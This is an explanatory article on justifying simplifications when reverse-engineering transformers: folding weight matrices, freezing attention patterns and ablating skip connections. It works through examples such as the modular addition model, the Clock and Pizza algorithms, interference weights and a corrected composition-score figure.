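# Justifying simplifications when reverse-engineering neural networks: merged weights, dropped paths and frozen attention

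## What gets simplified, and what a justification has to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training produces a network's algorithm automatically, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Researchers then use the finished weights to try to recover an algorithm that a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

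Researchers who reverse-engineer a neural network have complete access to it. They know every weight, can run any input, and can overwrite any intermediate value. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, knowing the implementation does not amount to understanding the system. Part of the difficulty is volume. Multiplying out the weights of a single attention head into a table from input words to output words gives about 2.5 billion entries, by Elhage and colleagues' count. The other difficulty is that engineers write a model in the form that runs fastest, which is rarely the easiest to reason about.

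A network's raw numbers may be easier to interpret than many people assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that researchers train to break activations into more readable units. This helps with the choice of units but still leaves too much to read, so researchers simplify first and bet that a human-understandable description exists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this as the field's guiding belief, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as an open conjecture. A simplification can therefore fail either because it was chosen badly or because there was nothing simple to find.

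### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, as a long vector of zeros with a single one. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into a shorter vector, to which many models add a vector $p_i$ that marks the position:

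$$x_i = W_E\,t_i + p_i$$

This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the stream has 768 dimensions. A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block:

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{norm}(x_i)$$

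$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{\,j \le i}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q^h\,\hat{x}_i)\cdot(W_K^h\,\hat{x}_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h\,\hat{x}_j$$

$$m_i = g\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{norm}(y_i)\big)$$

$$x_i' = y_i + W_{\text{out}}\,m_i$$

The index $h$ runs over attention heads, of which GPT-2 has 12 per layer. A head moves information between positions. It computes a query, $W_Q^h\hat{x}_i$, from the stream at position $i$, and a key, $W_K^h\hat{x}_j$, from the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights $A^h_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then uses them to average the values $W_V^h\hat{x}_j$, and the output matrix $W_O^h$ maps the result back into the stream. The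 four matrices act only in pairs, as $W_Q^{h\top}W_K^h$ (the QK circuit) and $W_O^hW_V^h$ (the OV circuit).

The MLP works on each position separately. Its function $g$ acts on one number at a time; the simplest choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of $m_i$ are the neurons, and GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. The bare $x_i$ in the equation for $y_i$ and the bare $y_i$ in the last equation are the skip connections. They add a block's input unchanged to its output.

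Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result with learned parameters. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The equations leave out biases, the constants that some models add after a matrix multiplication, because they can be included in the weights by adding an extra dimension that always equals one.

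After the last layer the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives one number per vocabulary token, the logits:

$$\mathrm{logits}_i = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{\text{final}})$$

A softmax turns logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on one prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct token, and it is usually averaged over many predictions. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A model that is certain of the right answer has a loss of 0 nats, and one that guesses uniformly among 113 options has a loss of $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$ nats. If the average loss rises by 0.1 nats, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has dropped by about a tenth.

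Vectors here are columns, as in Elhage and colleagues, so matrix products are read from right to left. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses rows, which reverses the order. The primer also explains that, because of the skip connections, each block only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Ignoring the final normalization, the logits therefore split into one contribution per component. Nearly everything else depends on this decomposition.

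### Rewriting, omitting, freezing

A single line from a well-known case contains two quite different simplifications. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The input is "a b =", and the model gives its answer at the equals sign. The stream has 128 dimensions, there are four heads and 512 neurons, and the model has no normalization, so its logits at the equals sign are exactly

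$$W_U\,(y + W_{\text{out}}\,m) = W_U\,y + W_U W_{\text{out}}\,m .$$

Nanda and colleagues work with $\mathrm{logits} \approx W_U W_{\text{out}}\,m$ and study the product $W_L = W_U W_{\text{out}}$ as one matrix.

Multiplying $W_U$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ together is an exact rewriting that changes no output on any input, so only the algebra needs checking. Elhage and colleagues recommend their merged form of attention for reading a model, even though they remark that running it would be "horribly inefficient". But exactness does not establish which parts of the model are meaningful. In a model without normalization, one can rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, and get identical behaviour from weights that look entirely different. Neither version of the weights is therefore enough to justify attaching a meaning to the stream's 17th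 coordinate.

Dropping $W_U\,y$ is an omission that algebra cannot justify. It relies on the empirical claim that, in this trained network, the path around the MLP contributes little that matters. The standard check is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative during a run of the model and measures what changes. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, while mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of inputs. The two give different results when an output is large but nearly the same on every input.

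Choosing a simpler model to study is different from omitting part of a model. Elhage and colleagues trained the transformers they analyse without MLPs, so their account of those models has no MLPs to omit. It is uncertain how far the findings carry over to ordinary transformers, where MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters. The team does omit part of a two-layer model when it sets aside the paths that run through two heads in succession, and it justifies this with an ablation that showed a small effect on the loss.

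Freezing means recording a quantity on one run and treating it as a constant afterwards. Attention patterns are the usual target, because the softmax makes them a nonlinear function of the input. Elhage and colleagues describe running the model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and using those patterns in place of fresh ones on the second. If normalization is ignored, the logits of an attention-only model then become a linear function of the tokens. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, draws the same step as a diagram in which every nonlinear operation in the attention block disappears. Researchers also freeze the divisor in LayerNorm.

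Freezing attention is the simplification most easily mistaken for an exact rewrite, because the frozen model reproduces the original's output exactly on the input whose attention patterns were recorded. The error appears only when someone changes a token or ablates a head, since the original model would then recompute its patterns while the frozen model keeps the recorded ones. A frozen model can therefore be used to describe how the parts of the original add up to its output on that one run, but any claim about what the original would have done under other conditions needs a further argument.

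### Same score, same outputs, same mechanism

Someone who says a simplification "works" may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that the simplified model scores as well as the original on average, in loss or accuracy. A stronger claim is that it gives the same output as the original on every input. The strongest is that it uses the same mechanism, so that its intermediate steps correspond to steps in the original.

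A simplified model can have the same average loss as the original network and still behave differently on individual inputs. Suppose a network adds hours on a twelve-hour clock, which makes 144 possible pairs. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 on the 12 pairs in which both numbers are equal, and 0.9 on the other 132. A simplified version gives it 0.01 on the 12 pairs that are six hours apart, and 0.9 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.48 nats, but they behave differently on 24 of the 144 pairs.

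Suppose we replace the simplified version with a table of the original network's logits for all 144 pairs. The table matches the network on every possible input, but it doesn't place the numbers around a circle and combine their angles, as the network might. If we replace the embedding of 7 with the embedding of 8, the network will treat every 7 as an 8. The table has no embeddings, so we can't use it to predict the effect of this edit.

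Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness, in their terms, requires that the intermediate values in the explanation closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs. If these values match exactly, so do the outputs, and if the outputs match, so does the score. Neither implication holds in reverse. When the intermediate values match only approximately, the outputs can still differ substantially, because small errors at each layer can add up.

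It is easy to find simplifications that change a model's outputs but leave its score the same, or even improve it. Nanda and colleagues replaced their model's logits with a weighted sum of five cosines of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, where $c$ is the candidate answer and each $w_k$ is a frequency. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, and using it lowered the loss on unseen pairs $(a,b)$ from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. The result is good evidence that the model's performance comes from the cosines. It also shows that the formula and the model behave differently, since the remaining 5% was making the model slightly worse. A reader can probably ignore that remainder when studying the algorithm, but needs it to predict the model's mistakes. Loss recovered, the share of the loss gap between an ablated model and the original that a simplification closes, also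 measures only average performance.

The mechanism claim is much harder to settle, and modular addition shows how hard. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places both inputs on circles and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm and argued that some networks use another one. In their Pizza algorithm the network averages the two points on the circle, and the direction of the midpoint determines the sum. For a single frequency $w$ the two algorithms predict these logits:

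$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor does not depend on $c$, so both formulas rank the candidate answers identically unless the two inputs sit on opposite sides of the circle, where the factor is zero. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for telling the formulas apart, but the sizes of the logits are informative. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the embeddings of a network with constant, uniform attention and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

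*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that these two apparent mechanisms, Clock and Pizza, are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, just as breadth-first search is the same algorithm whether a programmer uses a queue or a linked list. Later that year, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined whole groups of neurons together in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock network and the supposed Pizza network, the inputs to the first-layer neurons form the same flat disc, with two dimensions holding more than 99% of the variance. The paper concludes that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice,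 and supports this with hundreds of further training runs.

Throughout this dispute, the networks gave the same answers and the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remained. The judgment of whether those differences amount to two algorithms has changed, and it depends partly on how coarse a description one accepts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of a small network that computes the larger of two numbers as half of $|x_1-x_2| + x_1 + x_2$. A series of formal steps (removing a variable, merging two others, then merging their values) turns this into the rule "if $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, output $x_1$, otherwise $x_2$". The rule is right on every input, but it omits the size of the difference, which the network computes and an experimenter could tamper with.

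A mechanism claim therefore means little without a level of description, a set of inputs and a tolerance. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) include all three in their definition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Each explained part must match the corresponding part of the model to within a stated error on stated data, and one should prefer the simplest explanation that passes. They add that the data can include interventions as well as natural inputs, which makes the test more demanding.

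Even so, several explanations might pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and it mentions the pragmatic option of requiring only that an explanation support prediction or manipulation. That standard is usable for defending a simplification. If the aim is to forecast a model's errors, the simplified version has to be compared with the original on each input. If the aim is to edit the model, the simplified version has to predict the results of edits, which average loss on untouched text can't show.

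## Folding weight matrices together

Folding is exact because matrix multiplication is associative, so $A(Bx) = (AB)x$. Mistakes come from overlooking an operation between the matrices or from drawing conclusions that the product doesn't support.

### The standard products

Take the vector that one attention head adds to the residual stream at position $i$, leaving normalization aside for now. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are plain numbers, so the output matrix can move inside the sum:

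$$W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_V x_j=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

In the smallest GPT-2, $W_V$ maps 768 dimensions down to 64 and $W_O$ maps them back up. Their product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, which means that everything the head writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. The attention score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$) works the same way:

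$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)=x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_j$$

A token also reaches the output by a direct path that skips every layer. This path adds $W_U W_E\,t_i$ to the logits, so the product $W_U W_E$ is a table from current token to next token. A model with no layers has only this table, so the best it can do is learn how often one token follows another. In larger models, Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often holds pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

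Multiplying a first-layer head's two circuits by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two more token-by-token tables. $W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K W_E$ holds the attention score between any current token and any earlier one, and $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ holds the effect of an attended token on every logit. In a one-layer attention-only model, we can use these tables to predict some of the model's mistakes. If a single head attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the first table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the second links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no entry in either table depends on all three tokens of a phrase. Elhage and colleagues saw such errors frequently in their models.

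The last standard product joins two layers. If an earlier MLP writes to the stream with $W_{\text{out}}^{(1)}$ and a later one reads from it with $W_{\text{in}}^{(2)}$, then $W_{\text{in}}^{(2)}W_{\text{out}}^{(1)}$ gives how strongly each earlier neuron drives each later neuron through the stream. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights. They exist between any two layers, however far apart, because the layers in between only add to the stream. But they describe only the direct path. If a layer in the middle reads the earlier neuron's output and writes something in response, the virtual weight leaves out that effect.

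### Biases and normalization gains

Most real models have LayerNorm before every block, and many have biases. Write $\hat{x}$ for a stream vector after LayerNorm's subtraction and division, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned gain and shift. If the next step is a linear map with weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

$$W(\gamma\odot\hat{x}+\beta)+b=\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x}+(W\beta+b).$$

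The gain rescales the columns of $W$, and the shift becomes part of the bias. For example, let $W=(1\;\;2)$, $\gamma=(2,\,0.5)$, $\beta=(0,1)$ and $b=0$. The gain and shift turn the input $\hat{x}=(1,-1)$ into $(2,\,0.5)$, which $W$ maps to $2+1=3$. The folded map has weights $(2\;\;1)$ and bias 2, and also gives $2-1+2=3$.

Subtracting the mean is also linear. If every block and the unembedding read the stream through LayerNorm, the mean never reaches them, so one can remove it in advance from every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. Only the division is left in LayerNorm, because its divisor depends on the input and can't be folded into fixed weights.

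Each head may also add a bias $b_V$ to its values. Attention weights sum to one, so the average of the values contains exactly one copy of $b_V$ wherever the head attends. All the value biases in a layer can therefore move into its output bias:

$$b_O'=b_O+\sum_h W_O^h\,b_V^h$$

The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module in TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, carries out these steps on pretrained models. According to its documentation, users should turn off both shift folding and weight centring for models with RMSNorm. RMSNorm normally has no shift to fold. It also does not subtract the mean, so a block's output can depend on the mean, and removing it would change the model's output.

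The module can also centre the unembedding, which subtracts the same number from every logit at a position. This changes the logits but not the probabilities after softmax, which is one reason processed logits differ from the original model's. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for splitting logits into contributions from components, and raw weights for comparison with the original model. Since version 3.0, TransformerLens has left the weights raw by default, so two people who load the same GPT-2 model in different versions of the library may get different matrices.

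Exact rewrites of this kind can still change the result of an ablation. If a head has a large value bias, zero-ablating the head in the raw model also removes the bias, but in the processed model the bias remains because folding has already moved it into the layer's output bias. Mean ablation gives the same result in both models because the raw head's average output includes the bias. A report of a zero ablation should therefore state which form of the weights it used.

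### A worked example and the check

Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, a two-dimensional stream, and one head of dimension 1, with no MLP, normalization or position vectors:

$$W_E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_U=W_E^{\top},\quad W_Q=(1\;\;1),\quad W_K=(0\;\;\ln 3),\quad W_V=(1\;\;2),\quad W_O=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The input is "a b", so $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$. At the second position the query is 1 and the two keys are 0 and $\ln 3$. Softmax turns the scores 0 and $\ln 3$ into attention weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The values are 1 and 2, their weighted average is 1.75, and the head writes $(1.75,-1.75)$. The stream becomes $(1.75,-0.75)$, and the logits for a, b and c are $1.75$, $-0.75$ and $1$.

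The folded version uses two tables, with a column for each input token and a row for each output token:

$$W_U W_E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_U W_O W_V W_E=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\-1&-2&-3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The direct path contributes the column for b, $(0,1,1)$. The head contributes $\tfrac14(1,-1,0)+\tfrac34(2,-2,0)=(1.75,-1.75,0)$. The total is $(1.75,-0.75,1)$, as before.

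The same check on a real model compares the logits of the original and folded versions at every position on a varied set of inputs, or the log-probabilities if the unembedding has been centred. They must agree to floating-point precision. Computers round after each operation, so multiplying in a different order gives slightly different digits. A gap that shrinks by many orders of magnitude when both versions run in double precision came from rounding, while one that remains comes from a mistake in the algebra.

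Rounding can matter more in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many MLPs, because a tiny error can change which MLPs the model uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports half-precision logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for one such model, Mixtral, and suggests skipping the weight processing.

### What stops two matrices from merging

A nonlinearity between two weight matrices is the clearest obstacle to folding them together. For example, an MLP with two ReLU neurons that have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1 computes $|x|$, but the product of its matrices is $1\cdot1+1\cdot(-1)=0$. The neuron-to-logit map in the modular addition model avoids this problem because only the residual stream lies between $W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_U$.

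Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, sit between query and key. They rotate each query and each key by angles proportional to its position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the score becomes

$$(R_i W_Q x_i)\cdot(R_j W_K x_j)=x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}R_{j-i}W_K\,x_j .$$

With rotary position embeddings, a head has a separate QK matrix for each distance between the two positions, or 1,024 of them for a context of 1,024 tokens. Each is exact at its own distance. Leaving out the rotation gives the matrix for distance zero, where a token attends to itself, and this matrix is weak evidence of how the head behaves at other distances.

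Some models also normalize queries and keys before taking the dot product. With RMSNorm, the score is then the folded expression (gains included) divided by the size of the query and the size of the key. The query's size rescales all the scores at one position, which makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter without changing the order of the scores. The key's size varies between source positions, so it can change which of them scores highest. The ordinary normalization divisor also rescales whatever a block reads from the residual stream, so folded paths that pass through different normalization layers are not directly comparable.

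### Different weights for the same function

In the worked example, doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ changes the values to 2 and 4 but not the logits. For any invertible matrix $D$, a head with $DW_V$ and $W_O D^{-1}$ behaves identically to the original. The rows of $W_V$ are therefore as arbitrary as the coordinates of the stream. TransformerLens has an optional function that uses this freedom to pick a tidier pair of factors through the singular value decomposition. The best argument for folding is that the product $W_O W_V$ is the same for every choice of $D$.

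Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, count this freedom for queries and keys. Each head contributes one invertible matrix, so each layer of GPT-2 has $12\times64^2=49{,}152$ adjustable numbers that don't affect the output. They then ask whether one can rewrite a model so that the query matrix disappears. If the query matrices of all heads in one layer stack into an invertible square matrix $W_Q$, we can express the whole stream in new coordinates, $x'=W_Q x$. Every matrix that writes to the stream gains a factor $W_Q$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it gains $W_Q^{-1}$ on the right. In that layer the query matrix becomes $W_Q W_Q^{-1}=I$, so each head takes its own slice of the stream as its query.

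Karbevski and Mijoski prove that this works for any single layer of a transformer without normalization. It fails for all layers at once because of the skip connection around the MLP. Layer 1 needs coordinates $\Theta_1$ and layer 2 needs $\Theta_2$, so the rewritten MLP would have to satisfy

$$\mathrm{MLP}'(\Theta_1 z)+\Theta_1 z=\Theta_2\big(\mathrm{MLP}(z)+z\big).$$

The skip connection carries $z$ in the old coordinates, so the MLP would have to add the difference $(\Theta_2-\Theta_1)z$ to its usual output. A ReLU MLP of the same width generally cannot add this extra linear term. The proof holds for every layer if the MLPs have no skip connections, or if all layers share the same weights and so need the same coordinates.

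Normalization is a further obstacle, because a general change of coordinates alters a vector's length and therefore the divisor. Tied embeddings are also an obstacle, because many models set $W_U=W_E^{\top}$, and the rewritten matrices are transposes of each other only if $W_Q$ is orthogonal.

Karbevski and Mijoski also trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch with the query matrix fixed to the identity. The reduced model had 8% fewer non-embedding parameters and reached the same validation loss as the standard one, 2.944. Ordinary models cut to about the same size reached 2.955 or 2.956. The reduced models needed a different attention scale and a higher learning rate, and the comparison does not yet cover several random seeds. None of the proofs applies to the reduced models, because they had normalization, all the usual skip connections and tied embeddings. The experiment suggests that a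 transformer can learn to do without query weights, but it does not show that they can be deleted from a trained model.

### Interference: large weights that do nothing useful

Even where the algebra is exact, a large entry in a product of weight matrices may have no function. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream has to carry the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Models seem to do this through superposition, which means they represent more features (patterns in the input that the network tracks) than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. When a researcher expands the weights into connections between features, the overlaps appear as connections too.

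These extra connections are unavoidable because the bottleneck limits the rank of the table of weights between features. Suppose a layer should copy 100 features through a 20-dimensional bottleneck. The ideal table is the identity, but the real table $U$ has rank at most 20, so its squared entries sum to at least $(\mathrm{tr}\,U)^2/20$. If every diagonal entry is 1, that is at least 500. The diagonal accounts for 100, so the other 9,900 entries, which serve no purpose in the model, must have squares summing to at least 400, which makes their root-mean-square size at least 0.2.

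Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks of this sort and discussed two definitions of an interference weight: the difference between the observed weight and an ideal one, or a weight whose removal does not raise the loss. In their simplest model, retraining from a different random start reproduced the real weights but gave unrelated interference weights. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold on magnitude could separate them. Olah and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the note as informal and their confidence in it as low.

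Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) later gave a much firmer example in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, so every folded path is exact. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A poor choice of features can't explain the weight, because it connects two vocabulary tokens.

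Large weights are sometimes informative. In the same model, the strongest connections from a feature for Chinese text were useful, leading to Chinese punctuation and the leading bytes of Chinese characters. *Circuit Insights* (2025) found that two strong weight connections into a feature for the word "all" also appeared when the model processed a prompt. But the vocabulary tokens that best matched a feature by weights alone sometimes did not activate it.

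The remedy that Anthropic proposed in 2025 was to combine the weights with activation statistics. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, the adjusted weight is

$$V_{ij}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} .$$

Two features that never fire together now get a weight of zero. This matters in practice. Turner and colleagues recall that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) scores connections between pieces of weight matrices in much the same way, multiplying alignment by joint activity.

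The adjustment has its own drawbacks. A virtual weight of 0.01 with a co-activation factor of 50 outranks a virtual weight of 1 with a factor of 0.4, so the ranking may reflect which features occur together more than what the network connects. The adjustment handles inhibition even worse. If feature $i$ reliably switches feature $j$ off, the two are never active together, so the formula removes the connection even though it works perfectly. The result also depends on the text used to collect the statistics, so it no longer describes the weights alone.

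Turner and colleagues therefore measured effects on the output. They call a weight effective if removing it would change the model's predicted probabilities, and they estimate the size of that change. They call a weight helpful if removing it raises the loss. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest ones from "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Pruning by weight size instead raised the loss far more.

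There were still too many weights left to read. Expanding the model into virtual weights had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million, and nearly half of a random sample were helpful on average. Measuring helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation even at this scale. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would help more than a better filter.

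Scoring weights one at a time can also mislead when contributions from different paths cancel. For example, a feature that fires on line breaks in code receives position information through both the direct path and attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. Each folded path is correct, but reading only one gives the wrong explanation. On the direct path, the largest positive inputs come from token positions, which makes the feature appear to depend on its position in the text. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) raises the related problem that weights can interact when several are ablated together. Its test on Olah and colleagues' toy model keeps the top-ranked weights, sets all the others to zero at once, and measures the loss. With the paper's own ranking, the pruned model reached a lower loss than the full one, as expected if some of the discarded weights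 were harmful.

### Why a single matrix can mislead

The line-break feature is one case in one model, but *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof that covers a wide class of transformers. The proof concerns Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A natural guess is that a transformer predicting the next bracket will attend to the last bracket still open, which is the one a program would keep at the top of a stack.

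Wen and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer needs much less, provided its first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair of brackets should have no influence on later predictions, so its two contributions must cancel. Write $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ for the first layer's outputs on a matching pair, and $e$ and $e'$ for its outputs on any two closing brackets. Under mild conditions, optimal prediction at every length requires

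$$(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}})^{\top}\,W_K^{\top}W_Q\,(e-e')=0 ,$$

and with a large enough MLP after the attention, suitable weights that meet this condition are also sufficient. The constraint falls on the folded product together with the vectors it acts on, and many attention patterns satisfy it, including perfectly uniform attention. In experiments, models with uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy. Standard two-layer models reached at least 97%, and their attention patterns varied between random starts almost as much as random patterns would.

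Another of their theorems shows that, with high probability, one can closely approximate a target model just by setting some weights to zero in a random transformer with four times as many layers, each somewhat wider. Only half of these layers compute the target's function. The rest pass their input along, and they can be at any depth. One can therefore prune the large model to approximate two different targets, with any chosen weight matrix in a pass-through layer both times. The two pruned transformers compute different functions but have exactly the same entries in that matrix.

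This proves that such pairs exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The construction needs random weights and a modified LayerNorm that pruning can switch off. Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict work on whole circuits. The theorem rules out inferring what a model does from one matrix in isolation, and folding helps only to the extent that it includes the neighbouring matrices in the analysis.

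### When the summary of a product is wrong

Folded matrices are often too large to inspect, so researchers summarize them in a single number. To find out whether a second-layer head builds its keys from the output of a first-layer head, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}$$

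Here $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$, $W_{OV}=W_O W_V$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. They subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would give. In their two-layer model, the published figure showed only one first-layer head feeding the second layer. That head attends mainly to the previous token and supplies the keys for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

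The figure was wrong. To save time, the team's code for low-rank matrices reordered the factors in a product. This is legitimate for the trace and for nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for $AB$ and $BA$, but not for the Frobenius norm. With

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

$AB$ has norm 1 and $BA$ is zero. The code had in effect measured how much an induction head's queries come from the subspace that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads score highly on this measure, but most other kinds of composition do not show up.

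Elhage and colleagues later published a corrected figure next to the original. It shows that the link with the previous-token head is just as important, but that there is more composition elsewhere, and that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Their account of how induction heads work still held, but the original figure had wrongly shown almost no other composition in the model. Computing the score once from the fully multiplied matrices would have exposed the bug, but comparing logits could not have, because the model's outputs were never wrong.

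## Dropping a skip connection or another path

Folding doesn't change a model's outputs, but dropping a path does, so researchers have to justify dropping it with an experiment. The modular addition model is a good example because it has only 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues report a loss for almost every part they removed.

### The skip connection around the MLP

The model's logits at the equals sign are $W_U\,y+W_L\,m$, where $y$ is the residual stream after attention and $m$ is the vector of neuron activations. Dropping the skip connection around the MLP deletes $W_U\,y$, but the MLP still reads $y$. Only the unembedding comes after the MLP, so the deletion can't affect the logits through any later layer, and the path's direct and total effects are the same.

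When Nanda and colleagues zero-ablated this path, the loss rose from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $9.12\times10^{-7}$ nats. Mean ablation raised it to $7.25\times10^{-7}$. Accuracy did not change in either case.

In the first result, removing the path nearly quadruples the loss, but the increase is less than a millionth of a nat. Nanda and colleagues call the increase significant but set it aside because the baseline is so small. Converting the losses to log-odds helps reconcile these two readings. When a model is nearly certain of the right answer, its loss is approximately the probability it gives to wrong answers, and the log-odds of the right answer are approximately minus the logarithm of the loss. If every pair of numbers had the average loss, removing the path would raise the probability of a wrong answer from about one in 4.2 million to one in 1.1 million, and lower the log-odds of the right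 answer from 15.2 to 13.9, or by about 9%. This estimate is rough because losses vary between pairs and the hardest pairs dominate the average. But it suggests that one can leave the path out when explaining how the model finds the right answer, and should include it when explaining how confident the model is.

Other models have to be tested separately, and Nanda and colleagues repeated the mean ablation on several variants. In one-layer models trained on different fractions of the data, the loss again rose about fourfold and accuracy stayed at 100%. In two-layer models, where the last skip connection also carries everything the first layer wrote, the average loss rose from 0.020 to 0.046 nats and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 98.7%. In models trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training, the ablation lowered the loss slightly. Nanda and colleagues ignore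 the final skip connection in all of these models. This is harder to justify for the two-layer models because the ablation roughly tripled the number of wrong answers, although the losses varied widely between runs.

### The skip connection around attention

Zero-ablating the skip connection around attention raises the loss to 19.1 nats, and zero-ablating the attention heads raises it to 24.3. Guessing uniformly would give 4.73, so both ablations make the model assign high probability to wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both parts are crucial. The heads clearly are, because they are the only route by which $a$ and $b$ reach the equals sign, and without them the model produces the same logits for every pair.

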